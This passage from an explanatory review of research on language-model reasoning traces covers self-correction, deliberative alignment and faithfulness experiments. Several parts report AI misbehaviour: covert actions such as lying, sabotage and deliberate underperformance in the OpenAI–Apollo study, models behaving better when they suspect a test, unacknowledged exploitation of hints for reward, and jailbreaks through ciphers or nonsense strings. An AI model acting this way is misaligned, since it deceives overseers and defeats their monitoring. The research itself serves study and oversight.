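Accuracy may be low after a shift because models change course mainly when an attempt is already going wrong, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. For the smallest model, comparing attempts at the same mathematics problem reduced the accuracy gap between attempts with and without a shift from about 18 points to 8. The remaining gap may have the same cause, since one attempt may already have gone wrong before the shift while another had not. The training in this study was also light, raising the smallest model's mathematics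 score only from 31% to 35%, so the results may not carry over to models with far more training. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the models to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose by 8 points, so reconsidering could help even though the models seldom did so usefully by themselves.

A cleaner test is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a correct solution, or the same text with one arithmetic mistake added, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences as the model continued.

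| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after a planted error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

A standard measure of sensitivity subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate after converting both to a normal scale:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This measure rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the model became better at telling wrong steps from right ones, as the second account requires. But it also became more likely to interrupt good work. If one step in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of its "waits" would follow a real error. The gain depended on the training recipe. In versions of OLMo-3 that had already had supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning hardly changed how well such words signalled errors.

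### What a reasoning trace looks like inside

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds a fairly regular structure in R1's reasoning traces and divides them into stages. R1 first restates the problem and what it has to find. In the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem down and reaches a provisional answer. It then goes through one or more "reconstruction cycles", in which it reconsiders an assumption or tries another approach, often starting with "wait" or "alternatively". Some of these cycles produce a new idea, while others repeat earlier reasoning. Finally, it settles on an answer.

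R1's chatty first-person style comes partly from its training data. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples chosen for their conversational, human-like reasoning. R1-Zero had no such examples, and its traces were harder to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, think the conversational form itself matters. They compared R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the traces. At equal length, traces containing questions followed by answers were about 35 percentage points more common for R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, and traces containing shifts in perspective were 21 points more common. In the reasoning model's trace for one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five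 voices, including a sceptical checker and another that kept recalling similar reactions. The ordinary model's trace had a single voice, and its answer was wrong.

To test whether such behaviour affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small model trained on R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of components that people can often interpret. One component was active on words like "Oh!" in conversations. Strengthening it while the model played Countdown raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. They also applied the priming idea to dialogues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of the puzzles if it had first been primed with solutions written as dialogues, and 28% if primed with monologues.

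The intervention shows that something connected with expressions of surprise can improve results. It doesn't show that the model contains a group of debaters, and Kim and colleagues take no position on that. A simpler explanation is that the intervention made the model check its work and start again more often, both of which help in this game. The researchers found that verification and backtracking increased, and in a statistical analysis they attributed part of the improvement to such strategies.

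Much of this research also relies on one language model to label another's behaviour. Kou and colleagues tried two such judges on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. One judge's labels showed the rate of genuine revisions halving after reinforcement learning, whereas human experts found a rise from about 1% to 16%. The other judge's labels agreed with the experts' findings. Kim and colleagues did test their method on human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well.

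Other researchers agree that monitoring is valuable but doubt that existing models do it well enough. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, argue that a reasoning model lacks the separate meta level of Nelson and Narens's scheme, so they add a second model to supply it. This model judges each problem's difficulty and picks a strategy. While the first model works, software counts words such as "wait", and an unusual number of them triggers an inspection. If the second model finds an error, it inserts advice into the trace. On three sets of mathematics problems, the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 84.0% to 85.7% and the average response shrank by a third. Part of that reduction in length may come from the limit that Dong and colleagues also imposed on reasoning steps, rather than from better monitoring.

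### Reasoning about rules of conduct

A model that can check its arithmetic might also be able to check whether a reply follows its developer's rules. OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan introduced this idea as deliberative alignment in December 2024. Earlier safety training usually relied on examples of good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

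1. The developer writes the rules and collects requests, labelled by topic.
2. A reasoning model receives each request together with the relevant rules, and writes a trace that applies them, followed by an answer.
3. A second model that can see the rules grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
4. The developer removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the traces and answers. To produce such a trace from the request alone, the model has to recall the rules.
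5. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a model with access to the rules scores the answers. The OpenAI team hid the trace from this judge so as not to encourage deceptive reasoning.

In OpenAI's version, a model learns from examples it wrote itself. Others have since used a stronger model to write examples for a weaker one, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes.

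OpenAI used the method on its o1 models. In one example, a user hides a forbidden request in a simple cipher. The model decodes it, writes in its trace that the rules forbid helping, and refuses. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 was much harder to trick into giving harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Training on ordinary English requests carried over to encoded requests and to other languages, which suggests the model had learned more than a list of forbidden phrasings.

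In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, applied the method to a harder problem: stopping models from taking covert actions, such as lying about their work, secretly sabotaging a task or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote a short set of principles against such actions and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about them. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare but serious cases remained.

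After the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning traces that they might be in a test. The researchers altered the reasoning to check whether this mattered, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated and more when they didn't. So part of the improvement may have come from suspecting a test, and the models might behave worse in real use. A model that has learned to consider its situation before acting can consider whether it is being watched as well as what the rules require.

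### What the account predicts

If training teaches models to monitor their work, a reasoning model should be able to find its own errors when no test or user points to them, and correct more answers than it spoils. It should also have some self-knowledge, and so be less confident when its answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues cite conflicting studies of this self-knowledge, some finding behaviour that resembles metacognition and others finding that models are far from reliable judges of their own answers.

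The account also implies that if a model writes that a step is wrong and then corrects it, removing that passage should make the final answer worse. Monitoring that the model doesn't write out would be harder to test this way, and Qwen's later Countdown traces suggest that models may sometimes reject a wrong result without writing that it is wrong.

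## The third account: the trace is not a record of thinking

When a model writes "wait, that can't be right", it may only be imitating people who wrote this before correcting a mistake. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should call such text "intermediate tokens" rather than reasoning or thinking. They accept that these tokens improve answers and that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but they reject the assumption that a trace leads to its answer by steps a reader can follow and use to judge the answer.

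They start from training, which usually rewards a false trace as much as a sound one if the final answer is right. They also dispute DeepSeek's "aha moment", arguing that a person who says "aha" may have just had a realisation, whereas a model has no lasting internal state to change, and its next forward pass differs only in having "aha" in its input. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the pass that produced the word may already have detected something. OLMo-3, for instance, wrote "wait" far more often after planted errors than after correct steps.

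Kambhampati and colleagues worry most about misplaced trust. In an experiment by their group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, right or wrong, if they also saw a trace or a summary of one. In another, training a smaller model on R1's long traces worked better than training it on tidier ones, but people rated R1's traces the hardest to understand. The group concludes that trust should come from an outside check of the answer, and that developers should not rely on traces to monitor safety. They make an exception for requests to tools, which must be in a form the receiving software can process.

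As for why the tokens help, they suggest that a model learns to add something useful to its own prompt. For a task T, there may be an addition A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This formula doesn't require A to make sense to people. For example, strings of apparent nonsense can get a model to ignore its safety training. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative.

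### Valid, faithful and useful

The argument is easier to assess if one separates three properties of a trace:

- A trace is valid if its steps are correct for the problem and lead to the answer.
- It is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the answer.
- It is useful if the model answers better with it than without it.

A model might recall that 29 + 57 is 86 and then write out a correct addition. That trace is valid, but it is neither faithful nor useful. If a pupil makes two mistakes that cancel out and writes both down, the written work is faithful but invalid. Most of the experiments below measure validity and usefulness. Faithfulness is harder to test because it depends on what happened inside the network.

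### Search traces in mazes

R1's traces run to many pages of ordinary language, so checking every step is impractical. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a task where a program can do it. Each problem was a grid of 30 by 30 cells with walls, a start and a goal, and the answer was a list of moves from one to the other. Before the answer came a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open cells that it could explore next, and ranks each cell n by

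f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, gets 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest total and opens its free neighbours. Each line of the trace records one cell being opened or closed, with its position and both costs.

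The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct traces. Their checker replayed each new trace line by line. It rejected any trace that entered a wall, closed a cell that wasn't open, failed to reach the goal or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Right answers | Share of right answers with a valid trace |
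|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | The same kind | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | No loops, longer corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Random walls | The same kind | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | No loops | 40.8% | 89.0% |

The connection between valid traces and right answers was quite close on familiar mazes without loops, but it weakened on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues see only a loose connection. They trained another model on mazes that A* solves in 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes of that size, 87.9% of its right answers had valid traces. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2%, and about half of those solutions had valid traces.

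In the more surprising experiment, the researchers kept the problems and answers but shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the search record of a different maze. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

| Traces in training | No loops | No loops, after reinforcement learning | Random walls | Random walls, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
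| None | 10.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did better than those trained on correct traces. On cave-like mazes, which were absent from training, the random-walls model solved 95.4% when trained on shuffled traces and 62.1% when trained on correct ones. For models trained on correct traces, reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces they wrote more valid. In the random-walls model, it reduced the share of right answers with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%.

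In a smaller experiment with loop-free mazes, accuracy fell when some of the traces came from other mazes, and recovered when all of them did. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

The results with shuffled traces don't establish what an irrelevant trace contributes. Its content is very unlikely to be the reason, since nothing in the original training taught the model to store useful results there. The extra forward passes are a more likely explanation, as with filler tokens. If so, the results support the first account's claim that extra tokens add computation, but undermine the idea that the model follows the search it writes out.

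Trace length was also a poor sign of effort. On familiar mazes, harder problems got longer traces, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the model's trace length and that of A*. On mazes with random walls, the same model's correlation was 0.02. With no walls, where any direct route would work, a model trained on mazes solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote until it ran out of space.

### When the content matters

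Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on school mathematics and found a different pattern. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems in which all arithmetic is modulo 23. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. In a valid trace, there are 21 manatees and 21 glands per manatee, which gives 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 in total. A trace that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands in the addition gets the same answer but is invalid.

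The researchers trained small transformers on problems with up to 15 operations. When the training traces were correct, 0.5% of right answers to 15-operation problems came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% for 23-operation problems. About half of these invalid traces had no formatting or arithmetic errors, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Many of the answers were right by luck, for example because a wrong number was later multiplied by zero.

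They also varied the traces in training:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so traces from other problems were worse than useless here. On long problems, nearly all the benefit depended on relevant content. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes mostly change the layout, while longer word problems need more sequential computation, which fits the theorems about serial depth.

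But the scrambled traces show that relevant content can help even when it doesn't form a valid argument. The model learned to begin with an unreadable jumble of words and numbers, and none of its traces passed the checker. The model still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the one without traces.

### Traces that people struggle to read

Large models trained by reinforcement learning can also answer well while writing strange traces. R1-Zero mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one, which slightly lowered performance, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Kambhampati and colleagues take this as a sign that making traces readable lowers performance. The loss can't have been large, though. R1, which had also trained on readable examples, scored 79.8% on the AIME, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications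 for Generative AI* (2025), compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

OpenAI's o3 produced odder text, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", quoted in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025). The post offers several possible explanations. The words might belong to a private shorthand that is more efficient than English. They might add nothing to the reasoning directly but help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. Or they might be accidents, if training reinforced a meaningless repetition that happened to follow good reasoning. Removing the words should hurt accuracy a lot if they are shorthand, and very little if they are accidents.

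There is some evidence that some odd passages are accidental. In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen quotes Meta's report on its CWM model, which found that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training but can increase later, when some successful attempts contain it. Other odd passages have meaning. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research found that the non-Latin words often made sense as substitutes for English ones.

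The commenters disagree about how common illegible traces would be if developers did nothing to prevent them. One had read traces from many model families and found that o3's were unusually strange, while most of the others were close to ordinary English. Another suspected that developers had trained the more readable models to write that way. If so, their traces are readable partly because they were trained to look readable, and they are weaker evidence of how the models work than they seem.

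### Objections and replies

One objection is that a trace may carry information in a form people don't read. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens, which store the state of a computation between forward passes, from the English text readers see in them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that the intermediate results in traces mattered, but that deleting everything except numbers and symbols made little difference to accuracy. A model multiplying five-digit numbers did even better when a single special token replaced each written-out number.

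Kambhampati and colleagues can accept all this, because they object only to what users read into the tokens. But it limits their conclusion, because a trace that stores real intermediate results is a partial record of the computation, even if the surrounding prose contributes nothing. They also claim that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, but they overlook proofs like those of Merrill and Sabharwal, in which each token records a definite step. However, the proofs show only that a transformer can work this way, and a trained model may not do so.

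A more serious objection is that small models trained from scratch may not represent large ones, which have already learned from a vast amount of text what ordinary words mean. Valmeekam and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. They describe the results as largely consistent with their main findings, but the numbers point the other way:

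| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on | Familiar mazes | Mazes with longer corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Traces from other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Training on traces from other mazes worked no better than training on answers alone. Correct traces helped a great deal on the mazes with longer corridors, and every right answer from the model trained on them had a valid trace, on both kinds of maze. The results were less clear on some other kinds of maze.

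Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their group's experiments on question answering, in which pretrained models learned more from incorrect traces than from correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) reports a similar result for a pretrained model with a billion parameters. The researchers showed it eight short traces with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, before reinforcement learning on school mathematics. It then solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% after training on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the format from the examples and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. False examples can therefore be a useful start, but this doesn't imply that the model's later traces are false.

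In larger pretrained models, the content of a trace can clearly matter. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that when researchers changed the answer named in the traces of Qwen3 models, 40% to 58% of right answers on one set of questions became wrong. The strongest models can also write valid reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Checking a proof establishes that the answer is sound, but not that the trace before it was. Still, a model that can write a valid proof can presumably write valid steps in its trace too, so the shuffled mazes are a doubtful guide to such models.

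Whether a model relies on its trace seems to vary by task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model of 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the trace short at different points to measure how much the answer depended on it, and tested whether another model could work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question. During training, dependence on the trace fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other model's ability to work out the answer fell on 17. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well, so the trace was not useful. It was probably not a faithful account either, since the answer hardly depended on it. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more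 than 50 percentage points.

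## Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

Suppose a model writes two pages of reasoning and then answers "B". The reasoning may have determined the answer, or the network may have computed B before writing the first line, in which case it would have given the same answer without the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found signs of both, depending on the puzzle. The difference matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to judge an answer or to find out why an AI agent took some action.

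Researchers test this in three ways:

- They plant a hint that pulls the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. If it doesn't, the trace has left out a cause of the answer, but the rest of the trace may still have had an effect.
- They try to read the final answer from the network's internal activations, or make the model answer early, before the trace has reached a conclusion. If this works, information about the answer is already available, though the model might still change course.
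- They remove or change sentences and see whether the answer changes. This shows whether the answer depends on the text, but a text can steer the answer and still misreport the reasons for it.

### Planted hints

In a typical hint experiment, a model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. The researchers then ask again and add a hint pointing to another option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then looks for any acknowledgement of the hint in the trace. The result is a rate:

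acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledged hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

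Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size said little about its rate. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
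| The model itself gave this answer earlier | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young left out a sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, because it rarely worked.

The models were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Young also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model deliberates about a suspicious hint but can use a helpful one without deliberating.

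In Young's experiment, R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three judging methods to the same traces and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. Some methods accept any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to depend on it. These experiments show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but percentages from different studies are not comparable.

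Someone who reads only the final reply is even less likely to learn about the hint than someone who reads the trace. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a reply normally gives reasons for an answer without recounting how the model reached it.

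### What an omission means

A network combines many influences in parallel, and a page of text can't include them all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) therefore argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, much as people leave out some of what influenced them. If so, sampling more traces from the model should eventually produce one that includes the hint.

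They tested this on three small models by generating many traces for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, generating more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention. So incompleteness explains only some of the omissions. Even when it does, a mention in one of 16 traces is of little use to someone who reads only one trace.

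Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's effect passed through traces that never mentioned it. A model that has read that a professor favours C might write down reasons for C and then follow them. The written reasoning would then help decide the answer but leave out why the model argued for C. A hint experiment alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the trace had no effect.

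Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences on models' answers without adding any to the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions that differed only in the order of two items. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

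The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, collecting ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if

1. accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points,
2. the model leaned towards yes or towards no on that whole group of questions, and
3. the question it did worse on was the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
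|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but the criteria are strict and cover only one kind of contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning didn't mention most of the hints Anthropic planted. The model also had slightly more unfaithful pairs when it could reason for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, because it invented reasons for answers to some questions it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

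A more innocent explanation is that reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the different facts may then lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the model had written any reasoning. They don't claim to have settled which way the causation runs.

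### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Probes can also track an answer as the reasoning unfolds. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, requires several steps of scientific reasoning. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

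- A probe, trained on MMLU questions, read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer at once, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if there was one.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers quantified this by comparing how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose over a trace. A value near zero means they rose at the same rate.

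| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had given the final answer more than 90% confidence since before the first word. Larger models showed the pattern more strongly. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe started near chance even on recall questions, presumably because a small model can recall fewer of the facts immediately.

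If the later text adds nothing, cutting it off should not reduce accuracy, and the reduction is small. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens.

They also looked at passages where the model backtracks, reconsiders or expresses a sudden realisation. In traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of steps contained such a passage, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these passages express real uncertainty. The difference supports this, but the model still sometimes writes them for no apparent reason when its answer is already fixed. The passages also did not reliably come just before or after a change in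 the probe's reading.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step they checked whether the network already gave substantial probability to the right answer, and whether the text had reached it. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of those steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance.

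They also found that agreement tended to be lower in the settings where written reasoning improved accuracy most, which fits less well with the contrast between easy and hard questions. The useful steps may come early in those settings, and the model may then keep writing, but the measure can't show this because it records when an answer appears, not which sentence produced it.

### Does a readable answer mean a decision?

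A probe that finds "B" in the activations may have found a decision or just the word that the model is about to write. A trace that compares several options names each in turn, and the activations just before each name must contain whatever is needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (November 2026) tried to distinguish decisions from upcoming words in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

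The researchers used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They studied the position just before the model named a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared in the text. At this position, they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

| Model | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (chance 23.4%) | 22.1% (chance 18.6%) |
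| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (chance 24.4%) | 24.0% (chance 19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

But the objection doesn't explain away the results on recall questions. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had referred to any option by its letter. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was following the model's own choice. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to find out which difference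 reversed the result failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

The remaining part of the objection is that a probe's ability to read an answer doesn't show that the model has settled on it. In one of Boppana and colleagues' own examples, a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to another option.

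To show that an internal signal is a decision, researchers have to change it and see the answer change with it. Han and colleagues first tried to push the activations towards another candidate. They checked this method by applying it at the position where the model writes its answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then copied the whole internal state from a point just before the model named one candidate to a point just before it named another. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%, so the model could evidently write about a different candidate briefly without choosing it as its answer.

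### The sentences on which an answer turns

Changing the written reasoning tests its influence on the answer more directly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stopped changing halfway through, they inferred that it was already settled before the model wrote the second half. They warned that this is not a complete test of faithfulness, partly because a model can write an accurate explanation after reaching its answer.

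Cutting a trace short can also mislead researchers about which sentences matter. Suppose a model writes "convert the number to binary and count the digits" and does the conversion ten sentences later. If a researcher makes the model answer right after the plan, it can't, so the plan looks useless and only the calculation seems to matter. But the plan matters too, because once the model had written it, the calculation was bound to follow.

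Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. For each sentence S in a trace, they

1. generated 100 continuations from the point just before S, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place,
2. generated 100 continuations from the point just after S,
3. kept only those cases in the first group where T differed clearly in meaning from S, and
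4. compared the final answers of the two groups.

They defined the importance of S as

importance(S) = D_KL [ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where A′ is the answer without S, A is the answer with it, and T ≉ S means that the replacement differs in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if including the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

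By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which it went back on an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less, although they had ranked highest when the researchers made the model answer early. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A sentence such as "let me check the first digit" could determine whether the model corrects its answer, even though it contains no calculation.

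This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can decide an answer, and it supports the second account's emphasis on planning and changing course. But the sample is narrow: Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Problems chosen this way have uncertain outcomes, so something in the trace has to determine the answer. The analysis also excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is where Boppana and colleagues would expect performative text.

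Deleting a whole trace is a cruder test and can give misleading results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one known to be more faithful than the other. Removing the trace should have changed the more faithful model's answers more, but it changed them less. The size of the change apparently also depends on other things, such as how uncertain the model was before the trace.

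### When the task needs the trace

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider whether the model needed to write out its reasoning. METR made this argument in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which compared a trace to a tool that a model uses when a task is too long for a single forward pass. A model doesn't need that tool to understand a hint that a professor favours C. METR checked three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could use them without writing anything, so there was little reason to expect the hints to appear in the trace.

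METR then made the hints harder. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems they couldn't solve, each with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One was an email exchange with a riddle about how long a piece of pasta was if a donkey ate three inches and eight inches are left. The second email says to add 4 to the solution, which gives 15. For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to get the clued answer without any written reasoning. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if that probability was 1% or less.

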